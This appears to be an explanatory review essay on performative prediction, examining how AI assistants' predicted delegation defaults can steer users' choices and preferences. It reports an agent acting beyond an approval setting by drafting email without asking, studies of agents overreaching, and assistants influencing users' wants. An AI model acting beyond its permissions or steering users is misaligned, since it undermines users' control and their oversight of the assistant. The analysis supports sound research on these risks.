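# Performative Prediction and Induced Preference Shift in AI Delegation Defaults

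## What a predicted delegation default is and how it could change what people want

A delegation default is what an AI assistant does about a task or decision unless the user says otherwise. The assistant may act, suggest, ask, or leave the matter alone. A designer can set one default for everybody, but assistants increasingly set a predicted default for each user, based on a model's forecast of what that person wants to hand over. Once the assistant acts on the forecast, it changes the situation in which the user makes later choices. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction, meaning that using the model changes the outcomes it predicts.

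Email is the simplest case. Suppose an assistant drafts replies for a consultant, and for a month she sends nearly all the scheduling replies unchanged. A model trained on that record predicts that she would rather not handle such messages, so the assistant starts sending them without asking. She finds out a week later and intends to review the setting, but never does. Assistants that draft emails and assistants that send them are both on the market. Superhuman's *Email Assistant* drafts replies as messages arrive and sends nothing without approval, while Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, describes agents that find the information, write the email and send it.

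The consultant's case is a loop in which her past choices feed a forecast, the forecast sets a default, she makes new choices under that default, and the developer retrains the model on them. In the first month, the record holds decisions she made with a draft in front of her. After the switch, it holds mostly replies that were sent without her objecting. If retraining counts each of those as a correct forecast, measured accuracy goes up whether or not her wishes have changed. The model may have learned more about her, or she may have moved towards the forecast. The second is steering, which means lowering prediction error by changing people rather than learning about them, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

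### What leaving a default alone shows

Delegating means handing a task or decision to someone or something else. A choice is what a person does on a given occasion, including doing nothing. A preference is what she would rather have if she compared the alternatives with some attention, and an ability is what she can do unaided. The assistant's log contains choices, but preferences and abilities have to be inferred. Inaction is very weak evidence of either, because people also stay with a default when they have not noticed it, find it a nuisance to change, or take it for a recommendation.

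The consultant's silence is only weak evidence that she wanted a reply. Suppose she wants the assistant to handle a fraction *w* of the messages it answers, never objects to those replies, and notices and objects to an unwanted reply with probability *q*. The share of replies that go through unopposed is *w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *q*). If *w* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.2, that share is 90%. But the chance that she wanted any particular unopposed reply is 0.5/0.9, or about 56%, so her silence raises an observer's estimate only from 50% to 56%. If she gets used to the arrangement and *q* falls to 0.1, the unopposed share rises to 95% even though what she wants hasn't changed.

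Active approval can also mislead. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group first set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they mostly said yes. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group. A model trained on the approvals would predict that users are content to have these things done, while one trained on the rules would predict that they want to be consulted. Participants may have approved more readily because none of their own money or files were at stake.

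*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of wearable assistants, warns against treating every accepted suggestion as evidence of benefit or every dismissal as a permanent preference. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for AI agents and found two that turn a user's decisions during a task into standing policy with no way to prevent or undo the update. They object that a decision made once may not hold in all later circumstances.

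### Autonomy as a setting

How much an assistant does alone depends only partly on what it can do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and argues that developers can choose it separately from capability. The essay defines five levels by the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, a collaborator shares planning and execution with it, and a consultant gives direction while the agent leads. At the two highest levels of autonomy, the user is an approver and then an observer. In the email case, the user goes from approver to observer while the model and the mailbox stay the same.

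Other papers divide the range differently. *Proactive Computing* (2026) lists notification, recommendation, confirmation and automation, and the system switches between them according to risk and user preference. The assistant in *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) has a fixed ask-first default. It watches, makes a proposal, and carries it out only if the user accepts.

Amazon moved its Alexa assistant along this range in 2020. In September, Amazon's *Coming Soon* (2020) explained that Alexa told customers when it had a "hunch", for instance that someone had left the kitchen lights on at bedtime. In December, *Now Available* (Grossman, 2020) announced that customers could let Alexa switch the lights off itself, based on hunches it forms from their usage patterns. Customers had to opt in to automatic action. The suggestions are on by default, according to Amazon's *Turn Hunches for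 Your Smart Home Devices On or Off*.

Proactive assistants have since reached a mass market; Siegler (2026) noted in *Profoundly Proactive* that Meta's Muse still topped the App Store six weeks after launch. Research designs commonly predict permissions. Five of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's review take no explicit policy from the user and predict one from context, such as the user's query. The commercial agents they tried in mid-2026 usually asked before acting. In one exception, Anthropic's Claude chatbot, set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it answered that their prompt had implied permission.

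A forecast need not be specific to one person. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) surveyed 126 people about 14 in-car functions and used the results to build a tool that predicts a suitable autonomy level for a new function from its characteristics. The tool lacks the tight personal loop in which a driver's failure to object feeds back into that driver's own setting.

### Predicting what data a person will share

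The most detailed test of a personal forecast concerns access to data. An agent that books a flight may need a passport number, a payment card and a calendar, and asking about every item defeats the purpose of having an agent. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried to predict the answers. They gave 205 people in the United States vignettes, short imagined scenes in which each participant trained a futuristic assistant by answering 20 permission questions. For each piece of data, participants could answer "always share", "share, but ask me next time", "don't share, but ask me next time" or "never share".

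The predictor combined two models. A language model received a description of the participant (age, education, use of AI, attitude to privacy) and some of that person's earlier answers. A collaborative-filtering model, the kind that recommends films based on what similar viewers liked, compared participants with one another and passed its confident predictions to the language model. The combination matched 85.1% of the answers that Wu and colleagues had held back for testing, and 94.4% on the 25.9% of requests where its confidence was highest. With no history for the user, it matched 66.9%, and answers from only one to four earlier queries added 10.8 percentage points.

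Of the 7,563 answers in the data, 5,244 granted permission, so a rule that always shared would have scored 69%, slightly higher than the 66.9%. But that rule would give no protection, since it would grant every request people refused, whereas the model without history wrongly granted about 31% of them. Still, most of the useful personal information came from the history.

"Accuracy" here meant agreement with participants' own "always share" and "never share" answers. Wu and colleagues excluded "ask me next time" answers, which on average made up more than half of the total. That is reasonable for their purpose, because those answers contain no standing instruction to learn. But it is a serious gap for a delegation default, because people who answer "ask me next time" are refusing to hand the decision over. The study therefore gives good evidence that a model can often guess how people would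 decide once they have agreed to delegate, but almost no evidence about whether it can guess that they agree.

The participants also answered only once, in about 18 minutes, and the predictions never affected them. Wu and colleagues expect accuracy to improve in use as people generate more permission history. It may, but once the assistant decides routine cases itself, a growing share of that history consists of its own decisions that nobody overturned.

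### Learning how much autonomy a person wants

Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, treat autonomy as one of five dimensions of preference that an assistant learns, alongside timing, priorities, communication style and context. A typical autonomy preference is that the assistant must ask before any purchase over $50. They had a language model play 1,000 invented people through a week of daily life and trained a small model on roughly 100,000 of the resulting examples. The assistant then adapts to each user without further training. The user accepts, rejects or ignores each proactive move, and can rate each dimension from 1 to 5. The software uses rejected responses and the user's comments to compute a direction in the model's internal activations that leads from unwanted to wanted behaviour, and adds that direction whenever the model generates a response.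 Negative feedback strengthens the adjustment, which fades when no recent feedback supports it.

The main scores come from simulated users. The share of moments at which the assistant's decision to intervene or stay quiet matched the simulated user's view rose from 0.14 for the untrained model to 0.82 after training on the invented population. The trained assistant's score depended heavily on which model played the user. It was 0.88 with GPT-4.1, which had also helped generate the training data, and 0.40 with Llama-3.1-70B. In a separate study, 34 real participants preferred the personalized response in 62% of comparisons, but they were judging storyboards without knowing the invented persona or its history. When the assistant adapted to participants' own ratings over ten storyboards, average trust and satisfaction were higher than with a fixed assistant, but the groups were too small for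 a firm comparison. These results don't separately measure whether the assistant learned the level of autonomy the person wanted.

Xuan and colleagues count an ignored suggestion as a sign that the assistant got it wrong. If the assistant had acted by default instead of making a suggestion, the same inattentive user would have let the action stand, and a system that learns from objections would have counted it as a success.

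*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) presents Coco, a desktop agent that watches the screen, predicts whether the user would welcome help, offers it, and adapts to whether the user engages with or dismisses the offer. An agent that learned only from those reactions might learn to stay silent, so Coco also searches its records for times when it kept quiet and the user later got stuck, turned to an AI, or repeated the same operation. It then marks the earlier silence as a mistake. Repetition is weak evidence that someone wanted help, because people also repeat operations to practise. Shao and colleagues accept that these moments are possible opportunities to help, not confirmed preferences.

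Ten people used Coco for a week, and its average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. The score approximated F1, which is 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* counts suggestions that got a thumbs-up, *FP* those that users rejected or dismissed, and *FN* requests that users made while Coco was silent. All three depend on what users do, so the score would rise if forecasts improved, but also if users grew more tolerant of interruptions or stopped making unprompted requests for help. The study had no comparison group to separate these explanations. In a separate benchmark with simulated users, the same adaptation method on the same model raised the score for an "automation first" persona from 0.04 to 0.52 and left the score for a "learning-oriented" one, which wants help only when stuck, at 0.39. Shao and colleagues warn that continual adaptation may reinforce undesirable patterns of behaviour.

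### Three routes from default to want

A default that people simply don't notice changes their choices but not their preferences. It can create a want only if something about the person or their circumstances changes, which could plausibly happen in three ways.

Dependence is needing or expecting AI help to do something one would otherwise do unaided. The consultant takes on more clients because scheduling no longer takes up her time, and the clients come to expect answers within minutes. If she went back to scheduling without AI, she would have to take fewer clients or answer them more slowly. Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, expects "my AI agent didn't flag this for me" to become a standard excuse for missed email. If that happens, it would be a sign that other people's expectations are shifting too.

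Deskilling is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because the AI does the tasks a person would otherwise practise on. It matters little for choosing meeting times and more for writing a reply that turns down a client without losing them. As people lose the skill, they do the task more slowly and less well, so delegating it becomes the sensible choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* recommends the operator and collaborator roles where users are trying to build a skill, because direct engagement with a task fosters it.

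Habituation occurs when repetition makes people delegate or approve automatically, with less attention each time. Michael and Roesner point to earlier research in which people overwhelmed by permission prompts granted too much. In the calculation above, habituation is the fall in *q*. It can inflate the record of consent well before it changes any preference, though a person who has not considered a question for a year may come to prefer what she has been doing out of habit.

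### Four readings of rising delegation

Suppose the log shows that the consultant delegated 30% of her replies in January and 80% in June. At least four things could have happened:

1. The system learned an existing want. She never liked answering this mail, and the model found that out.
2. The user learned that the tool is reliable. She would always have handed the work to a competent assistant, and now has reason to think she has one.
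3. The user lost the ability to do without it. She delegates because her own replies have become slow or poor.
4. The user's taste changed. She can write the replies as well as ever and trusts the assistant no more than before, but she no longer cares to do them.

The log looks the same in all four cases. A withdrawal test removes a default or an AI aid and measures what people then choose and can do. It should expose lost ability, because her unaided work will be worse than it was in January. In the other three cases her work holds up, and she may well ask for the assistant back. Distinguishing an existing want from a changed taste requires an estimate of her baseline preferences, which are those she would have had without the system's influence. That estimate needs a measurement from before the default or a comparison with similar people who never had it. Distinguishing trust from taste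 requires a change in what she believes. If she delegated because she trusted the assistant, news that it has been making mistakes should cut her delegation sharply.

Induced preference shift is the part of a change in a person's preferences that a system's behaviour caused. The clearest case is a change in taste. Losing the ability to do a task can also make a person want to delegate it, because they would now do it worse themselves. Growing trust is usually harmless, since the user has learned something, but it can rest on bad evidence. If the consultant has stopped reading what the assistant sends, she will see fewer errors even if the assistant makes as many as before.

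## Theory of forecasts that change what they forecast

The consultant's log looks the same under all four readings, partly because the forecast helped to produce it. Economists had run into this problem by 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy, because a forecast published with enough authority changes what people do and so changes the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey of the field, *Performative Prediction* (2023), traces the modern theory from Morgenstern's objection to a 1954 reply.

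Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied by studying prices, and Herbert Simon by studying elections, where a published forecast can draw voters to the front-runner or to the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which do not affect the outcome, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can still come true. Let *R*(*θ*) be the outcome that follows from publishing the forecast *θ*, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true if *R*(*θ*) = *θ*.

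A square graph illustrates Simon's argument that such a forecast exists. Its horizontal axis is the forecast, its vertical axis is the outcome, and the two are equal along its diagonal. The curve of *R* runs from the left edge to the right edge, so if it has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. The published forecast is correct at that point.

In an example with invented numbers, an assistant forecasts the chance *θ* that the consultant will delegate a reply, and presets delegation for that share of her replies. She delegates 80% of the replies with the preset and 30% of those without it, so her overall chance of delegating is 0.8*θ* + 0.3(1 − *θ*) = 0.3 + 0.5*θ*. This equals the forecast when *θ* = 0.6. If the assistant forecasts 60% and acts on it, she delegates 60% of her replies, although she would delegate only 30% without the preset.

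### Retraining and the stable point

The 1954 result guarantees that a self-confirming forecast exists but gives no procedure for finding one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which founded the machine-learning field of the same name, studied developers' existing procedure of retraining a model on new data and redeploying it.

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map *D*(*θ*), which gives, for each model *θ*, the distribution of data that results from using that model. They define the performative risk of a model as its average loss on the data its own use produces:

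PR(*θ*) = the expected value of ℓ(*z*; *θ*), with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

Here ℓ is the loss, such as squared error, and *z* is an observation. The model *θ* appears in both the loss and the distribution, so a good model can be defined in two ways. A stable point is a model that has the smallest loss of any model on the data from its own deployment, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A performative optimum is a model with the smallest performative risk, where each model's loss is measured on the data that model would produce.

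In the example, suppose the developer first measures how often the consultant delegates with no default and gets 0.3. With 0.3 as the default, she delegates 45% of the time. The developer retrains, deploys 0.45 and observes 52.5%. The next forecasts are 0.525, 0.5625 and 0.581, and the gap to 0.6 halves each time.

The central theorem gives conditions under which retraining always settles like this. It uses three constants:

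- The sensitivity *ε* measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models differ by some distance, the distributions they produce differ by at most *ε* times that distance. The measure of difference is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least amount of probability one must move, times how far, to turn one distribution into the other.
- The smoothness *β* limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data change.
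- The strong convexity *γ* is the least curvature of the loss as the model's parameters change. A sharply curved loss has a well-defined minimum that small disturbances barely move.

If *ε* < *γ*/*β*, there is exactly one stable point, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most *εβ*/*γ*.

The proof compares two models a distance *d* apart. Their data differ by at most *εd*, so the slopes of the loss on the two datasets differ by at most *βεd*. Because the loss has curvature of at least *γ*, that difference can move the minimum by at most *βεd*/*γ*. Retraining therefore brings any two models closer together whenever *εβ*/*γ* is below 1, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining then converges to the same model from any start. For the consultant, *ε* is 0.5, and squared error has *β* = *γ*, so *εβ*/*γ* is 0.5.

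Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions does not hold. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey includes a later result that extends convergence to a model that updates after every observation, which is closer to an assistant that learns from each dismissal. The result requires the same limit on sensitivity, and the learning steps must get smaller over time.

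Retraining can converge to a delegation rate far above the rate without a default. In the example's formula, the stable point is the rate without a default divided by one minus the feedback. With feedback of 0.9, a user who would delegate only 5% of the time settles at 0.05/0.1, or 50%. The theorem still applies because 0.9 is below 1, but retraining approaches the stable point slowly. According to *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), the strength of the feedback, which slows convergence, also determines whether a model can give valid margins of error for its predictions.

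### Learning and steering

At 0.6 the consultant's forecast is perfectly calibrated, which means that the event happens as often as the forecast implies. It is still not the forecast with the smallest error. She delegates with probability 0.3 + 0.5*θ*, in which case the squared error is (1 − *θ*)², and otherwise it is *θ*². The average works out as

(0.3 + 0.5*θ*)(1 − *θ*)² + (0.7 − 0.5*θ*)*θ*² = 0.3 − 0.1*θ*.

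The expected error keeps falling until *θ* = 1, so the performative optimum is to preset delegation for every reply. She then delegates 80% of the time, and the expected error is 0.20, compared with 0.24 at the stable point. The forecast of 100% is 20 percentage points too high, but no other forecast has a lower expected error once its effect on her behavior is included.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts to show where such a gain comes from. Let *φ* be the model now in use and *θ* a candidate to replace it. Then

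PR(*θ*) = Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*)) + [Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) − Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*))].

The first term is the candidate's error on people as they behave now, and reducing it is learning. The bracket is the change in error caused by people's response to the candidate, and reducing that is steering. If the developer replaces 0.6 with 1, the error on existing data rises from 0.24 to 0.40. Her response then lowers the error by 0.20, to 0.20, so all of the improvement over 0.24 comes from changing what she does.

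Ordinary retraining minimizes only the first term. It does not optimize for people who are easier to predict, but it still moves the consultant from 30% to 60%. In this example, the shift doesn't improve accuracy. A forecast of 0.3 that nobody acted on would have an expected error of 0.21, lower than the 0.24 at the stable point, because an event that happens 60% of the time is harder to predict than one that happens 30% of the time.

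Steering does not always favour delegation. Suppose she would delegate only 20% of replies without a default, and the feedback is the same. The expected error becomes 0.2 + 0.1*θ*, which is smallest at *θ* = 0, so the most accurate policy is to switch the default off. Minimising squared error favours whatever makes her more predictable, which can be more or less delegation depending on how much she would delegate without a default.

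A developer can check whether a deployed model is stable by fitting the best model to current data and seeing whether it beats the deployed one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since nothing in the data there contradicts the model. But a developer generally can't tell from those data how people would behave under a different model. To find a performative optimum, the developer has to know in advance how people will respond or try out other models on them. Researchers have designed methods that deploy slightly altered models and adjust in the direction that improves results.

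Ordinary product testing could also steer users without anyone planning it. If a company compared defaults of 0.6 and 0.7 on enough users like the consultant, 0.7 would win with an error of 0.23 against 0.24. In the next test 0.8 would win, and so on up to 1. A team that chose defaults by their accuracy after deployment would be steering users, even if it thought of the tests as quality control. How far a company could push users this way depends on what the survey calls its performative power.

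### Thresholds and the limits of calibration

Simon's argument requires a continuous curve, but an assistant usually turns a forecast into one of a few settings. Suppose it asks first when it forecasts that the consultant will delegate 50% of her replies or less, and acts alone when the forecast is higher. If she delegates 30% when asked and 80% when the assistant just acts, then forecasts of 30% and 80% are both stable. Her behavior will therefore suggest that she wants little help if the model's first forecast is low, and a lot if it is high.

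If she resists, there may be no stable point. Say she delegates 70% of replies when asked, but when the assistant acts without asking, she takes back so many that only 40% go through. A forecast of 0.7 makes the assistant act, which yields 40%. Retraining then lowers the forecast to 0.4, so the assistant goes back to asking, which yields 70% again. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes a similar cycle from the 2020 paper, in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. It also cites a real case in which the outcome jumps at a cutoff. Wisconsin public schools gave extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a set level, and the chance of graduating jumped at that level.

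A forecaster can avoid the cycle by randomizing. In the second case, the assistant could randomize between forecasts just below and just above 0.5, so that it asks her about one third of the replies and acts on the other two thirds. She would then delegate 50% overall, which matches the average forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a similar approach works however outcomes respond to the forecast, provided that outcomes lie in a bounded range and the forecast does not change the features that the model uses as inputs.

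The method is a strong answer to Morgenstern and, unlike the 1954 result, includes a practical procedure. The forecaster runs an algorithm that is updated after every outcome, then makes each new prediction with a randomly chosen past version of it. One such algorithm, K29, uses its past errors on similar cases to pick a forecast at which they cancel, or an extreme forecast if no such forecast exists. Whatever happens next, the new error cannot add to the errors already accumulated. The final forecaster's calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of observations. The guarantee can cover many groups and forecast levels at once, a property called multicalibration.

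Perdomo then shows that a forecaster can be well calibrated and still have a large error. Suppose the chance of an event is *p* + 0.01 when the forecast *p* is 0.5 or less, and *p* − 0.01 when it is higher. A forecaster who randomizes between 0.5 and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated. But the event then has close to a 50% chance of happening, and the expected squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this setting. Forecasting 0 or 1 would reduce the error to 0.01, because the outcome would almost always match the forecast. When outcomes are yes-or-no, multicalibration implies stability, so a forecast can be stable under a measure of error and still be the worst available by that measure.

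Perdomo concludes that good forecasters have to influence the outcomes they forecast. That makes sense where everyone agrees on which outcomes are better, as with a forecast that helps more students graduate. There is no such agreement about delegation. In the consultant's case, the most accurate policy presets delegation for every reply, and the calculation doesn't include whether she is better off.

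Farina and Perdomo extend the guarantee to models that change inputs as well as outcomes. They consider "no regret" learning methods, whose average loss over time comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight. If the developer picks at random among all the models such a method has produced, the mixture is stable no matter how people respond. A single stable model may not exist, and when *εβ*/*γ* is above 1, finding one can be computationally hard even if it does. Common methods such as gradient descent have no regret when the loss is convex, and Farina and Perdomo suggest that this is why retraining doesn't usually cause runaway loops. In their sense, a loop is runaway if the developer keeps having a reason to change the model. The consultant's loop is not runaway by this definition, because the model stops changing at 0.6, even though her delegation rate has doubled by then.

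### Memory

So far the distribution map has depended only on the current default, so switching the default off immediately returns the consultant to 30%. Such a map can represent a default that changes choices only while it is on, but it cannot represent dependence, deskilling or a change of taste, all of which would outlast the default.

A small change adds memory to the example. The underlying rate, at which she would delegate with the default off, now starts at 0.3 and moves each period a tenth of the way towards the rate at which she actually delegates. If retraining is fast enough to keep the forecast always at its stable point, which is twice the underlying rate, the underlying rate grows by 10% each period.

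| Period | Rate with the default off | Forecast, and actual rate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.224 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.199 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.161 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.033 |

The straight-line formula breaks down soon afterwards, because the forecast would pass 1. If the developer removes the default after five periods, the user delegates 48% of her replies and stays at that rate, because in this example the underlying rate follows her own behaviour and nothing pulls it back. Her baseline preferences still correspond to 30%, so the lasting effect of the default is 18 percentage points. The formula doesn't distinguish a change in taste from a loss of skill.

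Judged by accuracy alone, the forecast looks good, since it is perfectly calibrated in every period and its error falls by 86%. But in this version retraining does steer the outcome being forecast, even though the developer only fits the latest data.

Research on performative prediction with memory mostly concerns slow adjustment. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the response depend on the history of deployed models, partly because different groups learn about a new model and adapt to it at different speeds. In the version Farina and Perdomo describe, the data in each period are a weighted average of the previous period's data and the data the current model would eventually produce. Li and Wai (2021), in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, represent people as a Markov chain, in which each person's next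 state depends on the present one. Their example is a loan applicant who needs months to build a credit history after a lender changes its criteria.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a newer survey, defines a model and a distribution as a stable pair if the distribution has stopped changing under that model and the model is the best fit to it. A model's long-run error is the error it would have if it were left in place until people finished adapting. Brown and colleagues give conditions under which the final distribution doesn't depend on where people started. Those conditions rule out the drift in the table, where the outcome of switching the default off depends on how long it was on.

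A withdrawal test needs at least two measurements, some time apart, to distinguish slow adjustment from lasting change. If the consultant has no lasting drift but adjusts slowly, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each period, and the developer removes the default when she is delegating 60%, her rate falls to 48% after five periods and to 34% after twenty. If the change is lasting, her rate drops to 48% as soon as the default ends and stays there. A single measurement five periods after withdrawal would give the same result in both cases.

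Farina and Perdomo guarantee a stable sequence of models even when the data depend on past models in an arbitrary way. A sequence is stable if no single fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data that actually arose. The forecasts in the table meet this condition because each one equals the true rate in its period. The guarantee is very general because it does not restrict how people end up behaving.

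Some drift also has nothing to do with the assistant, as the consultant might change jobs or her clients might start to write differently. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, treat each period's data as a mixture, with a share 1 − *α* that responds to the model and a share *α* that changes for outside reasons. Convergence gets easier as the outside share grows, because the limit on sensitivity rises from *γ*/*β* to *γ*/((1 − *α*)*β*), where *α* is the smallest outside share in any period. But the stable point now moves, and the extra error from retraining depends on how far it moves in total. Retraining works well if the outside changes are slow and badly if they are abrupt. A developer can't tell from a rising forecast alone whether the assistant is changing people, because the rise can reflect the assistant's influence, outside events or both.

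### What retraining can recover

A developer who suspected a feedback loop might try to work backwards to the original preference. Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that this is surprisingly easy under simple conditions. Hardt assumes that the average outcome is the sum of a stable signal, which doesn't depend on the model, and a feedback term proportional to the deployed prediction. The consultant's formula has this form, with a stable signal of 0.3 and feedback of 0.5.

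A developer can recover both the feedback and the stable signal from two rounds of retraining. The forecasts 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525 rise by 0.15 and then by 0.075. Dividing the second rise by the first gives the feedback, 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 × 0.3 from the second forecast gives the stable signal, 0.3. The developer needs no control group, but the method works only while the forecast is still moving, because at the stable point there are no changes to compare.

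Hardt also shows how to make retraining converge when feedback is strong. The developer adds a penalty *δθ*² to the squared error, which pulls every forecast towards zero. With feedback *b*, retraining converges if *b* lies between −(1 + *δ*) and 1 + *δ*, so a large enough penalty works for any strength of feedback. For the consultant, a penalty of *δ* = 0.5 makes the forecast settle at 0.3, her original rate. She delegates 45% of replies under that forecast, so it would look wrong, and a team that cared about calibration would probably remove the penalty. Choosing the right penalty also requires knowing the feedback in advance.

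Hardt proves that retraining with a penalty or a similar correction finds the direction of the stable signal, even if feedback is much stronger than the signal. For example, if clicks on a platform depend 90% on how the model ranks items and 10% on their quality, the ranking eventually follows quality. Retraining doesn't recover the absolute values, but a recommender mainly needs to put items in order. A delegation default needs a level, because the developer must decide whether the consultant wants a given kind of reply handled at all.

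Even the order of the forecasts is sure to match her original preferences only if feedback is equally strong for every task. Suppose that without defaults she would delegate 40% of her expense claims and 30% of her scheduling replies, and that the feedback is 0.1 for claims, which she checks carefully, and 0.5 for scheduling. The forecasts settle at 0.44 for claims and 0.60 for scheduling, so the model ranks scheduling first, although she would rather hand over claims. Hardt's equations allow feedback to differ across cases, and the settled prediction then need not align with the original signal.

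Memory causes a more serious failure. If the consultant's underlying rate moves a tenth of the way towards her behaviour after each round, the first three forecasts are 0.3, 0.45 and 0.54. Hardt's calculation would give feedback of 0.6 and a stable signal of 0.27, when the true underlying rate has risen to about 0.32. One round later, the estimates are 0.75 and 0.20, and the true rate is about 0.34. The calculation treats her lasting change as a temporary effect of a strong default, so its estimate of what she wants on her own falls while the true figure rises. Hardt notes that comparing steps no longer isolates the feedback if the signal or the feedback changes over time, and the question in delegation is whether the signal changes.

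### What accuracy checks can and cannot reveal

Accuracy checks show whether the forecast matches what people currently do, which helps with planning and with catching a broken model. They can also expose feedback when a forecast first goes live. In the example, the developer predicts 30% from data without a default and then observes 45%. The 15-point gap is direct evidence that the default changed her behaviour, provided nothing else changed at the same time. Retraining removes the gap, so a company that keeps only its latest figures loses its clearest evidence of the default's influence.

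Once the forecast has settled, its accuracy doesn't show how much it influences behaviour. At 0.6, the consultant's behaviour fits the formula 0.3 + 0.5*θ*. She would behave the same way if she delegated 60% whatever the default, or if she had no wish to delegate and simply followed the forecast. Without the default she would delegate 30%, 60% or nothing, respectively, but the log is identical in all three cases.

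Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove a general version of this. If the deployed model always gives the same forecast for the same inputs, the data cannot separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the inputs, because the two never vary independently. They find three situations in which one can separate them:

1. The forecast contains some randomness, so similar people get different forecasts.
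2. The model is more complex than the real relationship between inputs and outcomes, so its forecasts vary in ways that the inputs alone wouldn't explain.
3. The forecast takes only a few values while behaviour varies smoothly with the inputs, so a jump in behaviour where the forecast changes is an effect of the forecast.

All three conditions require the developer to record each forecast and what happened next. A developer could meet the first by switching the default for a small random share of tasks. An assistant that asks below a threshold and acts above it may already meet the third, since users just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike apart from the setting.

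Both approaches measure how a default affects choices soon after it takes effect. In the example, they would recover the 0.5 but wouldn't detect the underlying rate rising from 0.30 to 0.48, because they compare tasks or users that have all been through the same history. Detecting that rise requires a comparison with people who have gone without the default for as long as others have had it.

Another obstacle is that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume, as Perdomo does, that forecasts change outcomes but not inputs. That assumption fails when a delegation model learns from the user's past decisions, as the permission predictor by Wu and colleagues does, and the assistant's own actions become part of that history.

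The basic theory therefore fits delegation poorly in three respects. Continuity fails wherever the assistant switches between asking and acting, although the results on randomized forecasts show that this problem has a mathematical solution. The assumption of no memory fails if people lose skills, form habits or rearrange their work around the assistant. Finally, the response is unknown. The convergence theorem applies if *ε* is below *γ*/*β*, but nobody can look up *ε* for a user's inbox. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has collected a distribution map from real deployments. Such a map would cover only the models that somebody had tried, and they warn that collecting it could be very expensive or even unethical. Experiments on performative prediction use invented response rules, or real datasets with an invented response added.

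How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the feedback. If the feedback were 0.05 instead of 0.5, a user who would delegate 30% of the time without a default would settle at about 32%, and the loop would matter little in the short run. A small feedback could still add up if it had a lasting effect each month, so the rate of drift needs measuring as well as the immediate response.

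## Theory of assistants whose actions change what users want

Performative prediction measures a forecast's error, not whether the user is better off. Developers also train assistants to satisfy users, but if an assistant's actions change what a user wants, the developer has to choose which of the user's wants it should satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem and compares eight answers, none of which works in general.

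### A user whose reward function can change

Reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, in which the system takes an action at each step, the state of the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. The goal is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most total reward. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed function with a family of functions *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>, where *θ* is the user's cognitive state, meaning her preferences, beliefs, mood and anything else that affects how she rates an action. The assistant's actions can change *θ* as well as the outside world.

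Each reward function rates every possible action, including those taken when the user would be in a different cognitive state. A user can therefore object now to being manipulated later, even if she would enjoy it then. A single reward function that always matched her state at the time would leave out that objection.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, but he would want more of them once he believed them. Delegation can have the same structure. Suppose the consultant likes to write personal letters to her clients herself. Each time a letter is due, the assistant either writes it or leaves it to her. If the assistant writes it, she gets used to this and becomes "the delegator", who prefers to hand letters over. If the assistant leaves it to her, she goes back to being "the writer", who prefers to write them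 herself.

| Her current state | Rating if the assistant writes the letter | Rating if it leaves the letter to her |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | −100 | 0 |
| Delegator | +100 | 0 |

The −100 and +100 are Carroll and colleagues' values, and the zeros keep the arithmetic simple. Three definitions then apply:

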